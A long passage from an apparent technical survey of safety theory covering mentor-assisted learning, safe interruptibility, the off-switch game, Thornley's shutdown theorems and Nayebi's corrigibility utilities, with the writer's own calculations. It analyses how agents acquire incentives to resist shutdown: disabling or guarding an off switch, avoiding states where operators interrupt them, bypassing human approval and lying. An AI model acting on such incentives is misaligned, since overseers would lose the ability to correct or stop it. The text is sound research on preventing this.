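In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that recorded only size, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent has to measure how far an input is from earlier ones, but it does not have to know $L$ or the encoding.

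### Why a safe mentor is not enough

Even with local generalisation and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret of any such agent goes to 1 as $T$ grows. This holds even if the inputs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

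The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges but has a risk of $L/(2f)$ at the midpoint. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. Asking in one section therefore gives no information about any other, and the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

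The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of queries, so that most sections contain no queries. It also has to be much smaller than $T$, because a single wrong guess carries little risk. With $f=T$ and $L=1$, even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least about a 61 percent chance of surviving.

Suppose that $T$ is a million, $L=1$, and the agent queries the mentor 1,000 times in an environment with 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections contain no query, so the agent acts wrongly on at least about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000 (own calculation), whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

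The environment in this proof depends on $T$, because a longer run needs more sections. In any one of these environments, an agent that kept asking at a slowly falling rate would eventually learn the safe action in every section. So the theorem rules out a useful bound that covers all environments at once, but still allows eventual safety in each of them (own argument).

### Following a learner and asking when the input is unfamiliar

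To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The positive result assumes a fixed VC dimension $d$, whereas in the impossibility proof it equals the number of sections and so grows with $T$. The result also assumes that the probability of an input falling in any given region is at most $1/\sigma$ times what it would be under a uniform distribution, which prevents inputs from concentrating too heavily in a small region. The result also holds for arbitrary inputs if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure for the case where an adversary chooses each input after seeing the agent's earlier behaviour.

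Before the run, the algorithm replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it to within $\varepsilon$, and it gives each policy on the list the same weight. At every step, it does the following.

1. With probability $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm.
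2. If it did not ask, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
3. Among the inputs stored so far, it looks for the nearest one at which the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance is greater than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, it asks the mentor and stores the input with the mentor's answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Hedge limits the number of mistakes to about $T\varepsilon$. The distance check limits the loss from each one. When the agent takes an action without asking, the mentor has already taken the same action at an input no more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away, so by local generalisation the loss from a mistake is at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$.

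The recommended setting is $\varepsilon=T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. The number of mistakes then grows as $T^{1/(2n+1)}$, but the cost of each falls faster, as $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Multiplying the two gives the rate in the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right).$$

The number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, again up to constants and a logarithm. The same bound holds for the difference in total payoff. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation.

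For a million steps and one-dimensional inputs, $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ is 0.01, and the logarithmic factor raises the bound to 0.14. In ten dimensions, these figures are 0.52 and 7.2. Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The table sets $dL/\sigma$ and all constants to 1 and leaves the logarithm out of the query figures (own calculation).

| Run length | Regret bound, $n=1$ | Share of steps with a query, $n=1$ | Regret bound, $n=10$ | Share of steps with a query, $n=10$ |
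|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.43 | 22% | 5.9 | 80% |
| $10^6$ | 0.14 | 10% | 7.2 | 72% |
| $10^9$ | 0.02 | 3% | 7.7 | 61% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.003 | 1% | 7.4 | 52% |

In ten dimensions, the regret bound rises until the run reaches about 1.3 billion steps, and falls below 1 only at about $4\times10^{41}$ steps. Even in one dimension, including the logarithm raises the bound on queries to 1.4 million for a run of a million steps, so the theorem allows the agent to ask at every step.

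The approach fails altogether without local generalisation. If any departure from the mentor's action could mean certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for classes with finite VC dimension and spread-out inputs.

### Why longer runs have lower risk, and what restarting achieves

The bound falls as $T$ grows because each run length has its own agent. Within a single run, the probability that a catastrophe has happened can never fall. For one-dimensional inputs, an agent tuned to 10,000 steps asks for help when the nearest relevant input is more than about 0.002 away, while one tuned to a million steps asks when it is more than 0.0001 away. The second agent gets help about 100,000 times, compared with 2,200 for the first, and this extra help makes its run safer.

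An operator who tunes an agent for 10,000 steps and then runs it for a million loses this benefit. Because $\varepsilon$ stays at its original value, the bound grows at least in proportion to the length of the run. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it rises from 0.05 to 4.6 (own calculation).

Plaut and colleagues (2025) remark that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know $T$. These tricks restart the algorithm repeatedly, each time with settings for a run twice as long as the last. This works for sublinear regret, but it cannot preserve subconstant regret. With a perfectly safe mentor, a single agent's regret never falls as the run continues, so it can go to zero only if it is zero throughout (own argument).

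Doubling can, however, give an all-time guarantee. Let the stages have lengths $T_0$, $2T_0$, $4T_0$ and so on, and suppose that the risk in a stage of length $S$ is at most $C\,S^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where the constant $C$ absorbs $dL/\sigma$ and we ignore the logarithm. Adding up the stages gives

$$\Pr[\text{catastrophe ever}]\ \le\ \frac{C\,T_0^{-1/(2n+1)}}{1-2^{-1/(2n+1)}}.$$

The total is about 4.8 times the bound for the first stage if $n=1$, and about 31 times if $n=10$. It is finite even with the logarithm, and a long enough first stage makes it as small as the designer likes. The share of steps with a query still goes to zero. With $C=1$ and $n=1$, keeping the total risk below 1 percent requires a first stage of 114 million steps, or about 4 trillion with the logarithm. With $n=10$, it requires more than $10^{73}$ steps even without the logarithm (own calculation).

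This argument requires the mentor to be safe for all time, since otherwise the mentor's own risk has to be added and may sum to infinity. The constants $L$, $d$ and $\sigma$ must also hold in every stage. The inputs must stay within a bounded region, or the number of queries could grow too fast. The stages must also become longer, because stages of equal length each add the same risk.

The bound still holds for a new stage whatever happened earlier, because the theorem allows inputs and payoffs to depend on the past. The algorithm runs without knowing $L$, but a designer has to know $C$ to choose the first stage.

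### Earning reward where mistakes are irreversible

The survival objective compares the mentor and the agent on the same inputs, so it does not penalise an agent for steering into worse situations. It also does not measure reward. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while querying the mentor on a shrinking share of time steps. Their 2025 paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, shows that it can, under assumptions like those for the survival result. The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one learning problem into a solution to a harder one.

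The first reduction starts from an algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and learns the right answer after every step. Because the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, this algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class. The new version queries the mentor with probability $k/T$ at each step and learns only from those answers, which multiplies the number of mistakes by at most about $T/k$.

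The second reduction adds the distance check, so the agent follows the predictor when the state is familiar and asks the mentor when it is not. This works with any predictor that makes few mistakes. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set $d=L=1$, the recommended settings give about 32 mistakes over a million steps in one dimension, each adding at most 0.001 to the regret. The total regret is about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the 2024 algorithm, but the agent asks the mentor about 32,000 times instead of 100,000 (own calculation).

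The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and bounds its reward. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts, one from the agent visiting different states from the mentor and the other from it acting differently in the states it visits. To bound the first part, they use the freedom to choose the payoffs, which lets them count a transition into any set of states as the "catastrophe". The bound from the second reduction holds for all these choices at once, so at each step the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states.

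The regret in reward is therefore at most $T+1$ times the regret in the survival problem. Since the survival regret is subconstant, the regret in reward is sublinear, of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$. Over a million steps in one dimension, this is about 440,000 units of reward (32,000 without the logarithm). In ten dimensions, it is 7.4 million, more than the run could yield (own calculation).

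Unlike Mentee's theorem, this bound includes the full loss from entering a trap that the mentor would have avoided. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the algorithm has no stored experience at the first step, so it queries the mentor about which door to take.

For a class with a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, the bound requires the distribution of the next state to be spread out, which can be hard to meet in a deterministic environment. If the reference distribution gives equal weight to a million states and each action leads to exactly one of them, $1/\sigma$ is at least a million, and the bound is again uninformative for a run of a million steps (own calculation).

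### Comparison with other forms of help

Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, because it approaches the optimal policy even if the advisor takes the best action only occasionally. The agent of Plaut and colleagues is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, but it can handle infinitely many states and does not need to calculate the probabilities of a list of hypotheses.

The bound in Kosoy's 2019 paper grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, as $N^{3/2}$ up to a logarithm. Plaut and colleagues also say that it grows linearly with the number of states, but that number does not appear in the bound, and Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states to future work. The existing bound can therefore apply to a large environment with only a few hypotheses, provided one of them is true.

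Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, consider another kind of help, in which the learner can specify a policy and request sample runs of it, called rollouts. In a large class of MDPs with irreversible actions, the learner achieves what they call active regret of order $\sqrt T$, using on the order of $\log T$ sampled transitions. For a million steps, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14 (own calculation), far lower than the corresponding figures for a mentor.

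However, the constants depend on properties of the environment, including a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues, both the regret and the number of rollouts are linear in $T$ in the worst case. Rollouts also require a simulator or another way to try a policy without suffering its consequences, and there may be no such way to test the most dangerous actions (own argument).

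Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and they call that a major open problem. The list of policies can also be very long. For the 2024 algorithm with one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the upper bound on the list's length is 410,000 policies for a class of VC dimension 1 and about $10^{56}$ for dimension 10 (own calculation). Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data would remove the need to cover the whole state space with queries, which could significantly improve the bounds.

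An agent without a mentor can instead decline to act when an input is unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves sublinear expected regret for such an agent when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. That bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely learn where acting would help, and the paper proves that sublinear regret is then impossible.

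## Corrigibility: from the limit and the single round to a fixed number of rounds

The agents in the previous two sections ask for help when they are unsure. Operators may also want to stop or correct an agent that has not asked, but an agent that expects to lose reward by being stopped has a reason to prevent this. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for a corrigible agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates them roughly as follows.

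1. The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The original notion was somewhat wider. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) points out that it also requires the agent to repair a broken button and to let people modify its design.

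The second and third criteria are hard to meet together. An agent that expects more reward from continuing than from shutting down has a reason to disable the button. If designers give it too much reward for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best that Soares and colleagues achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

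The criteria do not specify the length of the run. Theorists have proved that versions of them hold in the limit, for a single round, and for a fixed number of rounds.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider an operator who repeatedly interrupts an agent while it is learning. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for a higher reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside.

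Orseau and Armstrong therefore make interruptions part of the agent instead of its environment. When the operator presses the button at step $t$, the agent switches to a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping all motion, with probability $\theta_t$. Otherwise it follows its own policy $\pi$. They call $\pi$ *safely interruptible* if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there is a schedule with $\theta_t\to1$ under which

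$$V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to0$$

with probability 1. The history $h_{<t}$ includes the interruptions so far, but both values assume that there will be no more. The agent should therefore end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. As with asymptotic optimality, there is also a weak version, which requires this only of the average gap.

The probability $\theta_t$ has to stay below 1 because an agent that operators always interrupt in some state might never explore its other actions there. Orseau and Armstrong prove that $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$ leaves enough exploration for an agent that explores with probability $c/\log t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. A schedule of $1-c'/\sqrt n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state also works if the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt n$ on that visit.

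With $c'=1$, the logarithmic schedule makes the button fail 11 percent of the time at step 10,000. An operator who presses it 100 times at even intervals up to that step can expect about 12 failures. The failure rate doesn't fall to 1 percent until around step $10^{43}$. A smaller $c'$ makes the button more reliable from the start but gives the agent fewer chances to explore in situations where operators interrupt it. With $c'=0.01$, the button fails about 0.1 percent of the time at step 10,000 (own calculations).

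### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values, one for each action in each state. After every step, both move the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times an estimate of the next state's value. For that estimate, Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes there, which during an interruption is the forced one. Sarsa therefore learns how much reward the agent gets when people interrupt it.

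A two-state example shows the consequence. In state $s_1$, action $b$ gives reward 0.9 and the agent stays there, while action $a$ gives reward 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, $a$ gives reward 1 again, but an interruption forces $b$, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is optimal and has a normalised value of 1.

With $\gamma=0.5$ and interruptions at least half the time, that policy is worth at most 0.875, less than the 0.9 from staying in $s_1$. Sarsa converges to staying in $s_1$, so it learns to avoid the only state where operators can interrupt it. Its value gap stays at 0.1 forever, which violates even the weak version.

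Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Their theorems for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite MDP in which the agent can reach every state from every other, so there are no traps.

Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows. Sarsa learns only about the policy it follows, so it is called on-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this distinction does not predict which learners ignore interruptions, since one on-policy generalisation of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning in the limit. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents learning together, but its theorem for agents that observe one another's actions still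 requires infinite exploration.

Orseau and Armstrong also cover deterministic computable environments, with or without traps. They modify Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent to explore more often, and prove that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible with $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$. The proof relies on exploratory bursts that escape interruption. If the operator presses the button at every step, the agent completes a 69-step burst around step $10^{30}$, as in the earlier example, without interruption with probability about $10^{-127}$ (own calculation).

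### What safe interruptibility leaves open in a finite run

None of these theorems gives a convergence rate. Q-learning can start from any table of values, including one that makes it avoid every state where operators might interrupt it. The theorem guarantees that this bias eventually disappears, but it doesn't bound the number of steps this takes (own argument).

The definition also differs from the criteria of Soares and colleagues. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to disable the button or to protect it. If the shortest route to a reward runs through the button's wiring, the agent will cut the wiring. In an MDP where every state is reachable from every other, such damage is always repairable, so the theorem for Q-learning does not cover a permanently broken button (own argument). Nayebi adds that interruptibility does not ensure that an agent is honest or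 that its successors will be interruptible.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ can approach 1 faster. They also mention scheduled interruptions, such as one hour every night at 2 a.m. An agent should prepare for these to minimize disruption to its work, which may require a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a single decision. A robot can take an action $a$ without human oversight, propose $a$ and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the human but is uncertain about $U$.

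A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is not negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then

$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks both $U>0$ and $U<0$ are possible. A robot that is certain about $U$ gains nothing by waiting and prefers to bypass or pre-empt a human who might decide wrongly. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

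Whether the robot prefers to wait depends on how often the human errs. Suppose $U$ is 1 with probability $p>½$ and −1 otherwise, and the human decides wrongly with probability $e$. Waiting has expected value $p(1-e)-(1-p)e=p-e$, and acting directly has expected value $2p-1$. The robot prefers to wait only if $e<1-p$, meaning the human makes mistakes less often than the robot's action is harmful (own calculation).

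The one-round theorem does not extend to a longer run in which the robot keeps learning. With $p=0.9$ and $e=0.05$, the robot waits in the first round. If the human approves, the robot's probability that the action is harmful falls from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. This is below the human's 5 percent error rate, so when the same action comes up again, a robot that considers only the current round acts without asking (own calculation).

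Hidden information can also weaken the incentive. In 2025, Garber and colleagues analysed a version in which the human and the robot each observe only part of the situation. According to Nayebi, they found that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less inclined to wait, because proposing an action also conveys information.

### Human control and human benefit

A robot that waits for permission can still do harm if the human gives permission carelessly. In 2023, Carey and Everitt identified three conditions that together rule this out in expectation. As Nayebi restates them, they are:

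- **Obedience:** the robot shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the human tells it to shut down whenever the action is worse in expectation than shutting down, given what the human knows.
- **Caution:** shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least zero.

Nayebi shows that without such conditions, neither corrigibility nor benefit guarantees the other. If an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the human always approves the action, a perfectly corrigible robot produces −2 every time. A robot that disables its off switch and then does something useful is beneficial but not corrigible.

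### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley's theorems concern the preferences of an agent that is already trained. They apply to one decision at a time and don't require a limit or a particular run length. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely.

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

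By the Second Theorem, a useful agent will usually have a preference between a short run and a long run. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might compare short and long runs that each yield zero to five facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer among runs of equal length, and its preferences are transitive and complete, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

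The Third Theorem shows that an agent willing to give up some reward now for more later will, in some cases, also give up reward now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and that more patient agents will give up more. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step forever unless a shutdown ten steps from now reduces its rewards to zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would give up as much as 90 units of immediate reward to prevent the shutdown. With $\gamma=0.3$, it would give up less than 0.00001 (own calculation).

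Designers could therefore make agents impatient, but Thornley expects this to make them less useful. Designers could also train agents to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could yet verify that the aversion covers every form of tampering and is strong enough to deter the agent even when tampering is unusually attractive.

Thornley is also exploring agents with incomplete preferences. One proposed agent has preferences only between trajectories of equal length. It prefers a long trajectory with five facts to a long one with four, but has no preference between either of them and a short one with three. The Second Theorem rules this out only for agents with complete preferences.

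Such an agent has no general reason to change how long it runs, but its lack of preference does not stop it from tampering with the button. The proposal needs a further rule for uncertain outcomes. One candidate is that the agent avoids any action that leaves it worse off at every possible run length. This would rule out guarding the button if doing so used up resources and left the agent with one fewer fact whether the run was short or long, but it would not rule out tampering that leaves the agent no worse off (own argument).

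### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi takes a different approach, which does not rely on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In a version of the game by Garber and colleagues in which the agent can also send messages, it maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

- $U_1$ is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- $U_2$ subtracts any change the agent makes to the probability that its off switch works.
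- $U_3$ is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$ penalises side effects, using a form of attainable utility preservation, the subject of the next section.
- $U_5$ is the usefulness of the outcome for the task, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights must satisfy $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5>0$, and the gaps between them must be large enough that no gain on a lower utility can compensate for a failure on a higher one. Suppose the agent acts without approval, and we change its policy so that it waits instead. This raises $U_1$ by 2. At worst, $U_3$ falls by 2, $U_4$ by 1 and $U_5$ by $2B$, so the change gains at least

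$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5.$$

If $\Delta_1$ is positive, an optimal agent never acts without approval. By the same argument, it never lies if $\Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$ is positive. It also avoids every penalised side effect if $\Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$ is positive, where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest non-zero penalty.

With $B=1$ and $|c_{\min}|=1$, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. If the smallest penalty is 0.01, $\alpha_4$ must be more than 200 times $\alpha_5$ (own calculation).

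For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent meets all of the criteria except the one about successors, which does not arise. This holds even if the human is irrational or poorly informed. If the human is vigilant and shutting down has an expected value of at least zero, the expected benefit is also at least zero.

An agent that learns the utilities imperfectly and plans imperfectly can still fail. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ bound the error in the learned total utility and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the shortfall from imperfect planning. The probability of failure in one round is then at most

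$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right).$$

The weights above give $\Delta_1=1$, $\Delta_2=3$ and $\Delta_3=1$. If both errors are 0.002, the agent fails with probability at most 2.3 percent (own calculation).

### From one round to $T$ rounds

In the $T$-round game, the agent can propose a new action each round and can create further agents, which inherit its five utilities. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its weighted utilities. It fails if, in any round, it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a penalised side effect. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker overwrites the agent's utilities, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave.

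Nayebi proves that an agent's probability of failure is zero for every $T$ if the agent learns and plans exactly and the margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are large enough. The required margins do not depend on $T$, and the proof allows for an infinite sum of later rewards, so the exact result also holds for an infinite horizon (own argument). An agent that meets these conditions asks for approval in every round.

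With errors, the probability of failure at any point in the $T$ rounds is at most

$$\varepsilon_\gamma\,C_\Delta\,\frac{\gamma^{-T}-1}{\gamma^{-1}-1},\qquad \varepsilon_\gamma=\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma},\qquad C_\Delta=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_0$ accounts for the effect of a change in one round on all later rounds. It equals $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$ is the largest possible reward in a round.

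To see where the last factor of the bound comes from, let $P_t$ be the probability that the agent acts without approval in round $t$, counting from 0. Making it wait instead gains at least $\gamma^tP_t\Delta_1$ in that round. It can change later rewards only in the runs where the agent would have failed, so it loses at most $\gamma^tP_t\varepsilon_0$ afterwards. The agent's errors limit the net gain to $\varepsilon_\gamma$, which gives

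$$P_t\le\frac{\varepsilon_\gamma}{\gamma^t(\Delta_1-\varepsilon_0)}.$$

The bound is the sum over all rounds and the three kinds of failure. Each round's term is divided by $\gamma^t$, so the bound grows exponentially with $T$. With $\gamma=0.3$ and $T=10$, the factor is about 72,600, so the bound stays below 1 percent only if $\varepsilon_\gamma C_\Delta$ is below about 0.00000014 (own calculation).

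Discounting gives late failures little weight, as with the delayed disasters described earlier. With $\gamma=0.3$, the tenth round has a weight of about 0.00002. A planner can therefore be within 0.001 of the optimum at the start and still be certain to lie in the tenth round, provided it loses less than 50 units in that round by lying.

A stricter measure of planning error removes the exponential growth. Suppose that after every history, not only at the start, the agent's expected discounted utility from that point on is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. The argument then applies to each round separately without the division by $\gamma^t$, and the probability of failure is at most $T\varepsilon C_\Delta$. For ten rounds, the factor is 10 instead of 72,600 (own argument).

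### Which discount factors the theorem allows

The bound requires all three margins to exceed $\varepsilon_0$. Nayebi reports that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ below 1/3 at best, when $|c_{\min}|=1$. For larger $\gamma$, he proposes reward clipping, which limits the size of each round's reward. The figure of 1/3 comes from raising $\alpha_4$ alone, but $\alpha_4$ must stay below $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, so they must rise too, which raises $\varepsilon_0$ further.

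The order of the weights alone lowers the limit to 1/9. Since $|c_{\min}|$ is at most 1, $\alpha_4>\Delta_3>\varepsilon_0$, and the three larger weights must exceed $\varepsilon_0$ too. It follows that

$$B_{\max}>4\varepsilon_0=\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}B_{\max},$$

which is possible only for $\gamma<1/9$. The condition $\Delta_1>\varepsilon_0$ also requires $\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+\tfrac12\varepsilon_0>2\varepsilon_0$. The weights then add up to more than $5\varepsilon_0$, and the limit falls to 1/11 (own derivation). The example with $\gamma=0.3$ therefore does not meet the theorem's conditions without clipping.

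Clipping every round's reward to the same range, from $-b$ to $b$, does not allow $\gamma=0.3$ either. The margins separate four levels of reward: acting without approval, waiting but lying, waiting truthfully with side effects, and waiting truthfully without them. Each of the three gaps between these levels must exceed $2b\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and together they must fit within a range of $2b$, which requires $\gamma<1/4$. Clipping later rounds more tightly than earlier ones could meet the condition but would amount to heavier discounting (own argument).

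The table gives the factor by which the bound multiplies $\varepsilon_\gamma C_\Delta$ (own calculation).

| Discount factor | One-percent horizon | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 (limit without clipping) | 2 steps | 16,105 | 2.6 billion | $7\times10^{19}$ |
| 1/4 (limit with equal clipping) | 4 steps | 341 | 349,525 | 370 billion |
| 0.3 | 4 steps | 176 | 72,600 | 12 billion |
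| 0.99 | 459 steps | 5 | 10 | 22 |

The factor would be small for a patient agent, but the margin condition excludes patient agents. It allows only discount factors that make the agent almost indifferent to anything more than a few steps away, and with these the factor is enormous after ten rounds. The limit of 1/11 holds for all weights in the required order, so enlarging the gaps between the weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggested in the first version of the paper, cannot work.

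### Loss of control and human benefit over $T$ rounds

People can also lose control gradually. Nayebi models this with a meter $L_t$ that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). As long as the agent does not fail in any of the ways listed above, the meter does not rise on average, and the theorem states that

$$\Pr\left[\max_{t<T}L_t>\lambda\right]\le e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

This bound is nearly uninformative. Since the meter never exceeds 1, the bound is lowest when $\lambda$ is close to 1, and even then it is about 0.61 for one round, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred (own calculation). Nayebi describes the probability as "strictly bounded away from 1", which is true for any fixed $T$, but the bound approaches 1 as $T$ grows.

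The same assumptions support a much stronger result. If the agent never fails and the meter starts at 0.05, then by Ville's inequality the probability that the meter ever reaches 1 is at most 5 percent, however long the run lasts. Nayebi starts the meter at 0, so it could not rise without sometimes falling below zero (own argument).

The theorem's last part concerns human benefit, measured against immediate shutdown. Let $g$ be the lowest expected task utility in any round when the agent does not fail. Let $p$ be the bound on the probability of failure from above, and $D$ the sum of the discount weights over $T$ rounds. The theorem then guarantees a benefit of at least

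$$(1-p)(g-B)D-\frac{2Bp}{1-\gamma}.$$

Nayebi notes that a useful guarantee requires $g\ge B$. Since no task utility exceeds $B$, this means $g=B$. The first term is then zero, and the second is negative unless $p=0$. The theorem therefore guarantees a non-negative benefit only for an agent that makes no errors and achieves the maximum task utility in every round (own argument).

The one-round version is less restrictive. With $B=1$, $g=0.5$ and the weights from the earlier example, it tolerates a combined error of up to 0.14 (own calculation).

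### The case for the result, revisions and replies

Nayebi argues for the approach in a forum post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. The post draws on a companion paper, which proves that the communication needed to align agents with people grows, in the worst case, with the number of objectives. Aligning an agent with all human values may therefore be intractable, but this approach uses only five utilities, and the four that rank above the task don't require agreement about ethics. Nayebi also calls the $T$-round theorem the first general corrigibility guarantee for more than one step, and stresses that the probability of failure grows only linearly with errors in learning and planning. The growth is linear for a fixed $T$ and $\gamma$, but its slope increases exponentially with $T$.

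Nayebi posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it that November. In the abstract, Nayebi originally claimed the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility, and now claims the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game. The first version also listed ways to estimate each utility with current language models. In the workshop version published in February 2026, Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-to-use solution for such models and that the control meter is only a device for the proof. For cases where $|c_{\min}|$ is small, Nayebi now suggests two optional changes to $U_4$, one of which rounds penalties up to multiples of a fixed amount. The $T$-round bound is unchanged.

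*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, by contrast states in its abstract that existing work offers no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance, based on predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty.

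A reader of Nayebi's post objected that an agent with strictly ranked goals would in practice consider only the highest one. Almost any action slightly changes the long-run probability of meeting that goal, so the lower goals would matter only if the agent was short-sighted and certain about the effects of its actions. Nayebi replied that $U_1$ to $U_4$ are tests of a single step, and only the task utility depends on the distant future. For example, the agent satisfies $U_1$ by waiting, whatever happens later. The reader accepted that the formal model achieves this, but thought the challenge would be building an AI system with the right kind of short-sightedness.

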